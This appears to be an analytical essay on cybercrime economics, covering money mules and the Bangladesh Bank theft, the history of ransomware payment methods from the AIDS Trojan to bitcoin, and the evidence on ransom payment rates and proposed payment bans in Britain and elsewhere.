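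The experiments show that thieves may use a stolen card within minutes, months later or apparently never, but not why a card went unused. The malicious code may have stopped working, the thief may have become suspicious, or nobody may have bought the card. None of the attempts was a transfer from a victim's bank account, so the experiments cannot test the claim about mules.

### How Bangladesh Bank lost $81 million and not $951 million

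Luck did much to limit the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. The thieves' 35 payment orders ended as follows:

| | Payment orders | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 35 | $951 million | 100% |
| Stopped at the New York Fed | 30 | $850 million | 89% |
| Sent towards Sri Lanka and returned | 1 | $20 million | 2% |
| Paid to accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million | 9% |

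Das and Spicer, who reconstructed the theft for Reuters, report that the hackers obtained the login of an employee who used SWIFT and spent late January testing their access. On Thursday 4 February, after most staff in Dhaka had gone home for the weekend, the hackers sent the New York Fed 35 payment orders in about four hours.

The Fed rejected all 35 orders because none named the next bank in the payment chain. The hackers corrected and resent them, and five, worth $101 million, went through automatically.

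The Fed had no system for spotting fraud in real time and usually checked for unusual payments the following day. None of the 285 payment orders Bangladesh Bank had sent it in the previous eight months were to individuals, so the new orders, most of which were, were very unusual.

A coincidence helped save most of the money. The Philippine bank's address in the orders contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match led Fed staff to look at the orders more closely, and 30 payments worth $850 million did not go out, Fortune reported. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Reuters it was a "total fluke". Four of the five orders the Fed had already paid also contained "Jupiter".

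A spelling mistake saved another $20 million. The hackers had written "fundation" instead of "foundation" in a payment to Sri Lanka. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, and a Sri Lankan bank both queried it with Bangladesh Bank. The payment was then cancelled and the money returned.

Nobody stopped the other four payments, of $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million, which went to individuals' accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation in the Philippines. The hackers had disabled the printer that printed Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT messages, so the bank's staff did not see the Fed's questions until Saturday. The staff then emailed the Fed at an address it monitored only on weekdays. The following Monday was a bank holiday in the Philippines, as The Daily Star noted. That Monday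 evening in New York, the Fed told Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted the other banks, but by then it was too late to recall the $81 million. Bangladesh Bank had recovered only $15 million of it when it went to court for the remaining $66 million, according to giga.law's *New York Fed to Assist Bangladesh's Central Bank After Cyber Heist*.

The theft is weak evidence that banks' checks are reliable, because the thieves might have taken much more if they had used a different branch address and correct spelling.

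The case does show that a thief does not always need many mules. The thieves used four accounts to move $81 million, which would have taken 9,000 transfers at $9,000 each. The number of mules an operation needs depends on how much the receiving banks will let through each account, so one careless bank can save a thief from having to recruit thousands of mules.

### Faster ways to keep the money

Instant payments weaken Florêncio and Herley's argument because banks have little time to reverse them. Systems such as the US central bank's FedNow deliver money within seconds, and the payments are final. An American consumer may still be entitled to a refund for an unauthorized transfer, but the bank is less likely to get the money back. Banks therefore have more reason to check payments before sending them or to limit their size.

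Thieves still need accounts in other people's names to receive instant payments, but they may need fewer. Florêncio and Herley note that if an account can take five fraudulent transfers before the bank freezes it, a thief needs only a fifth as many accounts. Faster payments make it easier to complete five transfers before the freeze. A thief who tricks the victim into making the transfer does not need a password.

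A thief who links a stolen card to a phone wallet can use the phone to pay in shops or sell the phone to someone else. This avoids sending goods to an address, which card thieves often do through reshipping mules who receive parcels and forward them. Two of the 36 attempts that Agarwal and Vasek recorded were to link a stolen card to a wallet. Both failed, like all the others in the experiment, so they show that thieves are interested in wallets but not how often the method works. The card issuer still has a chance to stop the fraud when it decides whether to approve the link.

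With cryptocurrency, gaining access is nearly the same as taking the money, because no bank can undo a transfer. In October 2026, thieves moved about $6.36 billion out of the exchange Binance in roughly 20 minutes, according to Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*. Binance said the next day that it had frozen just under half. The thieves needed no mules to take the money, but they may need them later to turn it into ordinary currency.

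### Are mules still scarce?

A shortage of mules probably still limits theft by bank transfer wherever banks freeze suspicious accounts quickly, but the direct evidence of a shortage is about 15 years old. More recent figures are better evidence of the supply of stolen access. Agarwal and Vasek cite one phishing group's claim to collect more than 100,000 cards a day, which may be exaggerated. They also cite industry figures showing that British losses from remote card purchases rose 11% in the first half of 2024, to £193.7 million. Card thieves were evidently finding ways to use what they stole, but these figures don't show whether bank mules had become easier to recruit.

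The two fraud cases at Grab that He and Loh describe suggest that cash-out points remain costly to replace, but those points included merchants as well as money mules.

To tell whether a shortage of mules limits theft, it would help to know how much criminals pay for a working mule account compared with a stolen login, and what share of hijacked accounts they try to move money from. The number of mules that banks catch is less useful, because it can rise when banks search harder as well as when criminals recruit more people. If mule accounts became cheap and thieves began trying to empty most of the accounts they broke into, protecting passwords would matter much more than Florêncio and Herley thought.

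## Why did ransomware stay small before cryptocurrency?

Before cryptocurrency, ransomware gangs could collect a few hundred dollars from each of thousands of home users, but they had no practical way to collect a large ransom from a company. Every payment method they tried limited how much victims could send, where victims could use it, or how much the gang could keep. Bitcoin eased all these limits, but demands mostly stayed in the hundreds of dollars for years after gangs began using it, so bitcoin alone does not explain why ransomware later grew so large.

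### A post office box in Panama

In December 1989, thousands of computer users in Europe, Africa and Australia received a floppy disk posted from London. It contained a questionnaire about AIDS and a hidden program now known as the AIDS Trojan. The program printed an invoice of $189 or $378 for "leasing" the software, payable to a post office box in Panama. According to Virus Bulletin (1990), the program then counted how often the computer started. After about 90 starts, it hid the user's files, scrambled most of their names and displayed a message to renew the lease.

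Victims had to send money abroad and wait for a disk to come back. The payment address also gave investigators a lead. Humanist's *Warning* (1989), a message circulated on an academic mailing list, reported that a search had found no company registered in Panama under the name on the invoice.

The scheme would probably have failed even with a better payment method. The program changed the names of files but not their contents, and by January a programmer named Jim Bates had written free software to undo the damage. The program took three months to lock a computer that was started once a day, so many victims could have removed it before they had any reason to pay. The FBI arrested Joseph Popp, an American zoologist, on 1 February. Virus Bulletin's March 1990 issue reports that he denied any financial interest in the company and said he had never made a penny from the disks. His British trial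 stopped because he was unfit to plead, according to WeLiveSecurity's *A Trojan Anniversary* (2009).

### Strong encryption with no way to collect

Young and Yung (1996) showed in *Cryptovirology* how to lock files so that only the attacker can unlock them. If a program locks and unlocks files with the same key, an expert may be able to find the key inside the program. Young and Yung used public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it.

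Their malicious program carries only the locking key. On each computer it creates a new random key, encrypts the files with it, encrypts the random key with the attacker's locking key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the random key. The victim sends the encrypted random key to the attacker with the ransom, and the attacker unlocks it and sends it back. The attacker never has to reveal the unlocking key, and a victim who pays cannot unlock anyone else's files, because every computer has a different random key.

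Young and Yung built a working version of their attack for the Macintosh that took up less than 7 kilobytes and finished in 12 seconds. They said much less about collecting the money. The program would display a telephone number, and the attacker would ask callers for a suitable ransom. The version they built demanded a data file instead of money. A victim could encrypt information and post it on a public bulletin board for the attacker to pick up, but in 1996 had no comparable way to hand over cash. Young and Yung did warn that criminals could hold electronic money to ransom if anyone introduced it. Their 2017 retrospective, also called *Cryptovirology*, says that some people who heard the idea insisted no victim would ever pay.

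CryptoLocker, the first ransomware to combine strong encryption with bitcoin payments on a large scale, appeared 17 years later. The gap suggests that payment was an obstacle, but criminals also took time to get the encryption right. *History and Evolution of Ransomware* (Nikkel, 2021) describes a 2005 program called Gpcode that encrypted files and asked for $200 through E-Gold or Liberty Reserve, two companies that ran private digital currencies. One version of Gpcode used a key that researchers could easily recover.

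### Premium-rate calls and vouchers

Criminals did better with cruder software and easier payments. In Russia in 2009 and 2010, they locked victims' screens, often with a pornographic image, and demanded a text message or call to a premium-rate number. O'Gorman and McDonald (2012) found in *Ransomware*, their investigation for the security company Symantec, that the charge could reach $460.

In 2011, gangs moved into western Europe with a new locked screen that claimed to come from the local police, accused the user of viewing illegal material and demanded a fine. Victims now paid by buying a prepaid voucher at a shop or petrol station and typing its code into the screen. The main voucher brands were Ukash and Paysafecard in Europe and MoneyPak in the United States.

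| Method | Amount | Loss when cashing out | Traceability | Reach | Who could shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post, 1989 | $189 or $378 | No resale needed | Police could watch the box | International but slow | Postal authorities and police |
| Private digital currency, from 2005 | $200 | Exchange fees | The company had records but rarely checked names | International | The company, or a government that seized it |
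| Premium-rate numbers, 2009–10 | Up to $460 | The phone companies' share | Each number had a holder | Usually one country | The phone company |
| Vouchers, from 2011 | Usually €50–150 or $200–300 | About 40–60% | Hard to follow once a code was resold | Countries where shops sold them | The voucher company |
| Bitcoin, from 2013 | No fixed limit | Exchange fees and any charge for hiding the trail | Transfers public, owners' names hidden | Anywhere people could buy it | Nobody could block a transfer, but exchanges could refuse to cash it out |

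Criminals made money from ransoms paid in vouchers. O'Gorman and McDonald examined a server that controlled one of the smaller screen lockers. On one day in 2012, 5,700 infected computers contacted it and 168 victims, or 2.9% of the total, entered what looked like valid codes. At $200 each, that was $33,600. If the same share of victims paid throughout the month, the gang could have collected about $394,000 before laundering costs. They estimated that all such gangs together made more than $5 million a year, and thought the true figure was probably much higher.

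The gangs kept far less than victims paid. They could not deposit thousands of voucher codes without attracting attention, so they sold them at a discount or paid a specialist to cash them. Europol's *Police Ransomware Threat Assessment* (2014) says such services cost up to half of the vouchers' value. In one campaign, more than 800 people in 11 countries paid over €70,000 within two days, but the criminals received only about €40,000. If cashing out had cost 5%, they would have kept about €66,500 from the same victims, or two-thirds more.

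Businesses that accepted vouchers could make cashing out harder still. Krebs on Security (2013) described a service that tried to turn victims' $300 MoneyPak vouchers into cash through an American betting site. The site required customers to bet their deposits and would not simply pay them back in another form. The service charged 60%, according to Boing Boing (2013).

### Why demands stayed in the hundreds

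Vouchers were badly suited to large payments. Shops sold many of them in amounts of 10, 20 or 50 units of the local currency. In 2016, Hollywood Presbyterian, a Los Angeles hospital, paid a $17,000 ransom in bitcoin. With $50 vouchers it would have needed 340 codes, and the attackers might have kept $8,500, half the ransom, after selling them.

The launderers also had limited capacity. Europol mentions a group that could launder €10,000 a day. The gang that collected $33,600 (roughly €25,000) in a day would have needed two or three such groups to launder it. Gangs could hire more launderers, but launderers relied on money mules, who were slow to recruit.

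A company could in principle have paid a large ransom by bank transfer, but the criminals would have needed about 111 mules to collect $1 million if each handled $9,000, as in Florêncio and Herley's example. The company could also have asked its bank to recall the money as soon as it had its files back. A careless receiving bank would have made the money much easier to collect, as it did in the Bangladesh Bank theft.

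A few extortionists demanded large sums before bitcoin. Nikkel lists a hacker who demanded $100,000 from the online music shop CD Universe for not publishing stolen card numbers, and another who demanded $10 million from the state of Virginia in 2009 for the password to encrypted prescription records. CD Universe did not pay. Criminals had evidently thought of large ransoms but had not made a routine business of them.

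Victims' willingness to pay also kept demands low. Most victims of the police-themed lockers were individuals, who could recover their computers by removing the malware. The Russian gangs had charged up to $460 by phone, more than most voucher gangs later asked for, so the voucher gangs were probably asking for less than victims could send. Symantec's *The Evolution of Ransomware* (2015) put the average ransom at $300, even though ransomware that encrypted files already favoured bitcoin. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2017) put the average demand in new types of ransomware at $544. If vouchers had been the only thing keeping demands down, bitcoin should have raised them much faster.

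### CryptoLocker and the move to bitcoin

CryptoLocker, which began infecting computers in September 2013, accepted both vouchers and bitcoin. Bitcoin was still rare in ransomware at the time. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by Kharraz, Robertson and colleagues, analysed 1,359 ransomware samples from 2006 to 2014. About 88% asked for vouchers or similar prepaid payments, 10% used premium-rate numbers, 1% made victims buy something from an online shop, and 28 samples, or 2%, accepted bitcoin. These figures count versions of the software rather than victims or income, so a successful program with few versions would barely show up in them, while one family of screen lockers, Urausy, supplied 38% of the samples.

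Kharraz and colleagues also collected 1,872 bitcoin addresses from online discussions among CryptoLocker's victims. About 73% of the addresses had only two transactions, one to receive the ransom and one to move it on. Nearly 69% were active for ten days or less. The gang apparently spread its income over many short-lived addresses so that none would stand out to an exchange.

Bitcoin payments were in one respect easier to follow than resold vouchers. Anyone can inspect bitcoin transfers, whereas voucher codes could change hands without leaving any record (Kharouni 2012). In *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end*, Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues used these public records to estimate what ransomware gangs earned. They collected payment addresses from victims' reports and by deliberately infecting their own computers, then sent tiny payments to some of these addresses and watched where the money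 went. When a single transaction spent money from several addresses, they inferred that the same gang controlled all of them.

The researchers traced $16.3 million from 19,750 likely victims of five ransomware families over 22 months, an average of about $826 per victim. Two families, Cerber and Locky, received almost 88% of it. The total is a minimum because the researchers left out families whose payments they could not identify reliably, including CryptoLocker. That is about $8.9 million a year, compared with Symantec's minimum of $5 million a year for the voucher gangs. Neither figure covers the whole trade, so the comparison cannot show how much ransomware grew, but it does not suggest that gangs' incomes suddenly became enormous once they had bitcoin.

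Gangs paid in bitcoin no longer depended on a voucher company, but they still wanted ordinary money, so authorities could now put pressure on the exchanges that converted it. Huang and colleagues found that many gangs cashed out through BTC-e, a Russian-run exchange. Locky alone sent it $3.2 million, 41% of all the money that left the gang's addresses. American authorities later seized BTC-e, and police arrested its operator. Other gangs relied on it less, and some used mixers, services that pool many people's bitcoins to hide where each payment came from. Cerber sent about 7% of its money to a mixer.

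### Did cryptocurrency cause the boom?

Bitcoin let ransomware gangs receive payments of any size that no company could reverse, and they did not have to sell it at half price. Huang and colleagues add that vouchers had limited how many victims could pay, because each brand was available only in certain countries. At least a third of the Cerber ransomware's income, $2.6 million, came through two exchanges that required a Korean phone number and took payment in Korean won. Many of the victims who used these exchanges would probably have found it hard to pay by voucher, because Ukash, Paysafecard and MoneyPak sold mainly in Europe and the United States.

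It is much harder to show that bitcoin caused the later boom. Bitcoin had existed for more than four years when CryptoLocker appeared, and ransoms in the millions became common only several years after that. Gangs also adopted bitcoin and strong encryption at about the same time. According to Symantec, the preferred payment method in 2015 was still vouchers for screen lockers, but bitcoin for file-encrypting ransomware. Victims of file-encrypting ransomware had more reason to pay, whatever the payment method, because removing the malware would not restore their files.

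Bitcoin may have worked better for ransomware than for the booter vDOS because people who had lost the only copy of their files had a much stronger reason to learn how to buy bitcoins than vDOS customers did, who could do without the service. Ransom notes also usually included instructions.

The turn to large organisations probably raised ransoms more than any other change. Nikkel dates this turn to between 2015 and 2020, when gangs began to research their targets, destroy backups before encrypting anything and, from 2019, threaten to publish stolen data. An organisation that cannot operate can lose more in a day than a home user would ever pay. But a gang that spends weeks breaking into a company needs a way to collect a large ransom, and vouchers did not offer one. Bitcoin and the choice of richer victims together therefore explain the growth in ransoms better than either does alone.

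Insurance could have contributed to the growth of ransomware by increasing the amount companies could pay. But it cannot explain the growth among home users between 2013 and 2016, since few of them would have had ransomware insurance.

Franchising, in which a gang supplies its ransomware to others for a share of the ransoms, also helped the trade grow. Huang and colleagues found 118 partner codes in messages sent by Cerber infections, and eight of those partners accounted for just over half of the infected internet addresses. But Europol had already seen developers offering ransomware kits for a share of the profits when most victims were paying by voucher. Bitcoin probably made these partnerships more attractive, because less of the income went to launderers.

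Cerber let victims reach their payment pages through Tor, an anonymous network that made the gang's servers harder to find but did not move the money. Safe havens also mattered, because gangs could expect to keep operating if the local police left them alone. But Russian-speaking gangs were running ransomware well before bitcoin, so safe havens alone cannot explain why ransomware grew when it did.

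Without cryptocurrency, ransomware would probably have survived as a trade in small ransoms. When the company behind MoneyPak stopped selling it, the gang that ran Reveton, one of the largest police-themed lockers, asked for Ukash and Paysafecard instead, as iTnews' *Extortionists upgrade Reveton ransomware* reported. Other vouchers could replace MoneyPak for payments of $200 or $300, but none could have handled a $1 million ransom.

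## Can ransom payments still be choked off?

Ransom payments have fallen by about 30% since 2023, apparently because more victims refuse to pay. Attacks do not seem to have become rarer, and their damage has not clearly fallen. Some governments ban certain victims from paying, or plan to, but there is very little evidence on whether such bans reduce attacks.

Because no company can block a bitcoin payment, the authorities have shifted much of their attention to victims, who can refuse to pay.

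### What gangs collect

The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis counted about $820 million in ransoms for 2025 and $892 million for 2024 in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The 8% fall is probably not real, because the company keeps finding payments after a year has ended. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million. If the 2025 figure grows in the same proportion, it will reach about $900 million.

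The real drop came earlier, in 2024, when payments fell sharply from their 2023 peak of about $1.25 billion. *Ransomware Payments Dropped Dramatically Last Year* (Scott, 2025) covered the decline.

Gangs meanwhile claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, and their claims reached another record in the third quarter of 2026. The security company GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims that quarter, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026). Other trackers reached similar totals, with 2,627 reported in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) and 2,830 in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

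Such counts can rise without any increase in attacks because they rely largely on leak sites, where gangs name victims to pressure them. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies a year and name only those that refuse to pay. If the share that pays falls from 60% to 30%, the number of companies named rises from 400 to 700, a 75% increase from the same number of attacks. Some gangs also repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' sites, as the incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis. Attacks have probably increased, but perhaps by much less than the counts have.

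### The falling price of access

Gangs often buy access to a victim's network from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access. According to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ, cited by Chainalysis, the average price fell 69%, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ attributes this to competition, automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of passwords stolen by malware.

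Cheaper access to networks has not brought gangs more money, as one would expect if victims' willingness to pay limits gangs' income. But the fall in prices is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Darkweb IQ describes much of the cheap access as hard to use, and full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium. The average price may therefore have fallen partly because brokers are selling more low-quality access.

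Access was also never a large expense for ransomware gangs. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what the gangs collected, so even free access would hardly have changed the gangs' profits. Access still matters to some extent, since Chainalysis found that ransom payments rose above their usual level in the 30 days after brokers had a day of unusually high income. But that pattern may also arise because brokers sell more when gangs are already planning more attacks.

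### Why payment rates disagree

Recent estimates of the share of victims who pay range from 15% to 48%, mostly because they cover different groups. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, counts its own clients. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reported that 23% paid across all kinds of extortion, a record low at the time. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of clients who faced only data theft paid, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*. In the third quarter, nearly 80% of such cases ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

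The security company Sophos instead measures payment among victims whose data the attackers managed to encrypt, and its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of them paid. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) reports that the telecoms company Verizon, which examines data breaches, found that 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay.

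| Source of the figure | Victims counted | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Clients whose data was only stolen | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Coveware | Clients whose data was only stolen | Third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint | 29 clients in negotiations | Third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% |
| Coveware | All its extortion clients | Third quarter of 2025 | 23% |
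| Chainalysis | Not defined | 2025 | 28% |
| Verizon | Ransomware victims in the breaches it examined | 2026 report | 31% |
| Sophos | Victims whose data was encrypted | 2026 report | 48% |

The highest figure is compatible with the lower ones. Sophos found that 56% of attacks encrypted data. If 48% of the victims whose data was encrypted paid and nobody else did, 27% of all the organizations attacked paid a ransom.

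Changes in the Chainalysis rate are harder to interpret. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists earlier rates of 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024, although TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives 62.8% for 2024. A drop from over 60% to under 30% in one year would be an extraordinary change in victims' behaviour. Sophos' latest rate is close to its four-year average of about 50%. If Chainalysis compares payments with the victims that gangs claim, the surge in claims would have lowered its rate even if victims' behaviour had not changed.

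Average ransoms can be misleading too. Among Coveware's clients, the mean payment in the second quarter of 2026 was $1,880,612, while the median was $150,000. A few very large payments can produce such a gap. If nine victims pay $150,000 each and a tenth pays $17.5 million, the mean is about $1.9 million. Coveware attributes the high mean mainly to Silent Ransom, a gang that stole confidential files from prominent law firms. In the third quarter, the mean fell to $1,025,278 and the median rose to $400,000.

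Gangs can earn less even as the average payment rises. GuidePoint's clients who paid a ransom sent an average of $321,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up from $240,000 a year earlier, but the share of clients who paid fell from half to about a fifth. The average across all cases, including those where the client paid nothing, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. Only about six clients paid in the later quarter, and Hinton notes that GuidePoint's cases tend to be severe.

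### Paying for silence

Many recent refusals to pay involve stolen data. Victims with good backups have little reason to pay a gang that only encrypts their files, so gangs also began stealing data and threatening to publish it. Some then stopped encrypting files altogether, which saved them work.

The gang CL0P tried this on a large scale. It repeatedly found or bought a way to exploit software that many companies used to store or transfer files, stole data from all of them and demanded money from each one. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) gives estimates based on the cases the company handled, from which the number of paying victims follows:

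| Software exploited | Organizations affected | Share that paid | Implied number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None seen | None seen |

Until the Cleo campaign, the gang could make up for the lower payment rate by finding more victims. MOVEit probably produced more paying victims than either of the two campaigns before it, even though only one in 40 paid.

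Coveware points out that many MOVEit victims could work out what the gang had taken, and that the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Neither explanation fits CL0P's next campaign, which exploited Oracle business software in 2025. The data was often sensitive and victims generally could not tell what had been stolen, yet few negotiated or paid. This suggests that companies had changed their minds about what a ransom buys.

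A victim that pays for a key can check that it unlocks the files, but nobody can check that a gang has deleted its last copy of stolen data. Police who took down the LockBit gang in 2024 found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, thieves stole customer records from a software company called Klue, and somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a different criminal group had kept samples. Chat logs leaked from Silent Ransom later revealed the names of several victims that had paid to keep them secret. A company that pays must also still meet any legal duty to notify customers and regulators.

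### The case for banning payment

Extortion can be very profitable even at today's payment rates. Suppose an attack costs a gang $10,000 in access, software and labour, and each paying victim sends $400,000, the median in Coveware's latest figures. The gang breaks even if one victim in 40 pays. When the share that pays falls from 50% to 20%, the gang's average profit per attack falls from $190,000 to $70,000, still a strong reason to continue.

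Attacks on large companies can cost much more than this. For example, a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a ransom in return for access through a work computer. But cheap attacks are deterred only if almost every victim refuses to pay, and individual victims have little reason to refuse.

Suppose a company would lose $1 million by rebuilding its systems without the attackers' key. If it pays a $400,000 ransom, it loses another $400,000 to disruption, so paying saves it $200,000. But the ransom also gives gangs money and a reason to attack someone else. If each extra attack costs its victim $800,000, paying does more harm than good if every four ransoms lead to more than one extra attack. The company has no financial reason to consider this, because the next victim will almost certainly be somebody else.

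Victims as a group might be better off if none of them paid, but each one saves money by paying. A ban on payments is meant to solve this collective-action problem by making the decision for everyone.

A ban is harder to justify if the victim cannot easily recover. If rebuilding would cost $5 million, paying saves $4.2 million, and a ban would save victims money overall only if each ransom led to more than five extra attacks. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that number. A ban therefore makes most sense where refusing to pay is cheap, as it usually is when the gang offers only a promise to delete data.

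Hospitals are the hardest case for a ban on ransom payments. A ransomware attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, which provides pathology services to hospitals in London, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). Paying does not restore a hospital immediately, since staff still have to unlock and check its systems. But if paying would shorten the disruption at all, a ban puts current patients at risk for the sake of future ones.

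Victims may also pay in secret. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *UK government measures to tackle ransomware* argues that an organization unable to recover will be tempted to pay without reporting it. The police would then learn less about attacks, and the gang could threaten to reveal the illegal payment.

The commentator also mentions concerns that gangs will turn to more destructive tactics. Gangs have a reason to do this soon after a ban begins, to test whether a government will really leave a hospital or a city's services offline. If the government gives in once, gangs will learn that they can still get paid by attacking targets the public cannot do without.

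### What existing bans can tell us

North Carolina was the first American state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms, and Florida followed in July 2022. North Carolina's law covers the whole public sector, including courts, schools and the state university, StateScoop reported. It also forbids public bodies from communicating with the attackers. Florida's law allows this and appears to leave out school districts and universities, according to Mondaq's *Florida Follows North Carolina in Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Ransoms*.

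Officials in North Carolina defended the ban partly as a way to speed up recovery. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, one of them said that when victims no longer decide whether to pay, the state's cybersecurity task force can focus on restoring services. The task force includes the state's technology and emergency departments, the National Guard and local government specialists, and it usually sends people to the site of an attack. This help may matter more to a small town than the ban does.

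No one seems to have published a comparison of attacks on public bodies before and after either law. Experts who spoke to GovTech doubted that bans would reduce attacks, and Brett Callow, a ransomware analyst, told StateScoop that gangs might put more pressure on organizations that could still pay. A convincing test would have to compare public bodies in the two states with those elsewhere, check whether attacks moved to private companies, and separate the effect of the ban from that of the extra help. Any one state's public bodies suffer so few attacks each year that chance could easily hide a modest effect.

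Italy has longer experience with a similar policy. In 1991 it began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they could not pay ransoms. Kidnapping for ransom largely disappeared, but the freeze was only one possible reason. Kidnapping had also become a political issue, law enforcement had changed its behaviour, and the drug trade offered criminal groups another source of income.

Some families paid despite the law. Kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days, cut off parts of both his ears and demanded 10 billion lire, then about £3.4 million. They received 5 billion, as The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported. *Ransom Kidnapping*, an encyclopedia entry by Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon on the economics of the crime, concludes that limiting families' ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may affect how long victims are held and how many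 die.

Ransomware gangs are probably harder to deter than Italian kidnappers were. A kidnapper has to hide and feed a victim for months, at constant risk of arrest, so a lower chance of payment could make the crime not worthwhile. A ransomware gang can attack many organizations at once from a country that will not arrest its members. But a ban on ransom payments by public bodies should be easier to enforce than Italy's freeze on families' assets, because auditors can inspect a council's accounts, while a family may be able to borrow from friends.

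### The British plan

On 3 December 2026 the British government confirmed that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. In the same announcement, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (Cabinet Office, 2026), it promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves. The ban will cover demands based only on stolen data, and organizations that break it may face fines (Zorz, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, 2026, citing the BBC).

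Medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. The government's earlier proposal covered all victims (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

The government has also left out what it called a payment prevention regime. Victims not covered by the ban would have had to tell officials before paying, giving them a chance to block payments that broke sanctions law. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Ransomware reform* explains that victims would then have received proof that they had followed the procedure, which they could show to any broker arranging the payment. Brokers could then have refused customers without that proof. A report made after the payment may help the police trace the money, but it comes too late to stop the transfer.

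None of these measures is in force yet. The National Security Bill is meant to put them into law, and the government has not yet published the National Cyber Action Plan that will contain them. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the plan was originally due by the end of 2025 and that officials were most recently aiming for 9 December 2026.

The ban's direct effect on gangs' income will be small. Participants in a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a British defence think tank, thought Britain probably had only a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. If the true figure is 5% and the ban covers a quarter of those victims, full compliance would affect little more than 1% of attacks worldwide. British organizations would bear the harm from refusing to pay, and most of the benefit from reducing gangs' income would go to other countries.

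Banning ransom payments helps Britain much more if gangs learn to avoid its public services. Some of the workshop's participants doubted that they would, because most attackers take whatever access they can get. The government also does not plan to publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered, so attackers may not know which of them are forbidden to pay. But a gang that breaks into a hospital or council by chance can usually find out whose network it is in before it encrypts anything. If it were sure that the victim would not pay, it might abandon the attack or only steal the data.

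The ban at least applies to organizations that might otherwise pay often. In Sophos' figures, 72% of state and local government bodies paid, the highest share of any sector. They may pay because their backups are weak, and if so, a ban without money for recovery would hurt them badly.

### Reporting duties and sanctions

Australia has no general ban on ransom payments, but since May 2025 it has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million to tell the government within 72 hours of paying one. These reports could eventually settle some of the disagreement over payment rates, although they depend on victims being willing to admit they paid.

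Sanctions ban payments to particular people and groups. The law firm McDermott's *Ransomware: To Pay or Not to Pay?* says they have been the main legal obstacle to paying a ransom in the United States. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, and paying them is already illegal there. Enforcement is less certain. Martin reported that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

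Sanctions work best when a few well-known gangs carry out most attacks, which is no longer the case. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest gang, Akira, accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases. A year later, no gang accounted for more than 6%, so sanctioning any one of them would have affected far fewer payments. A victim may also be unable to tell whether a new gang includes sanctioned members of an old one.

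### Has lower income meant less harm?

Gangs' income has fallen, but the best evidence suggests that the harm they do has not. Sophos put the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident, up 11% in a year, and found that attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, up from 50%. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did an estimated $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis counted worldwide that year.

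Harm might have been even greater if payments had kept growing after 2023, because gangs would have had more money to spend on attacks and more reason to carry them out. But a lower payment rate mostly benefits future victims, and the available figures cannot show how many attacks never happened.

The shift from encryption to data theft probably reduced the harm from disrupted services, since a hospital can keep treating patients while a gang threatens to publish its files. Stolen records can still embarrass or endanger the people in them for years. If victims stop paying for silence, gangs may go back to shutting down computers. Coveware predicted this in February 2026 and repeated the warning in October, because encryption has always been better at making victims pay. The evidence so far is mixed. Sophos found more encryption, while fewer of Coveware's cases reached encryption in the second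 quarter of 2026.

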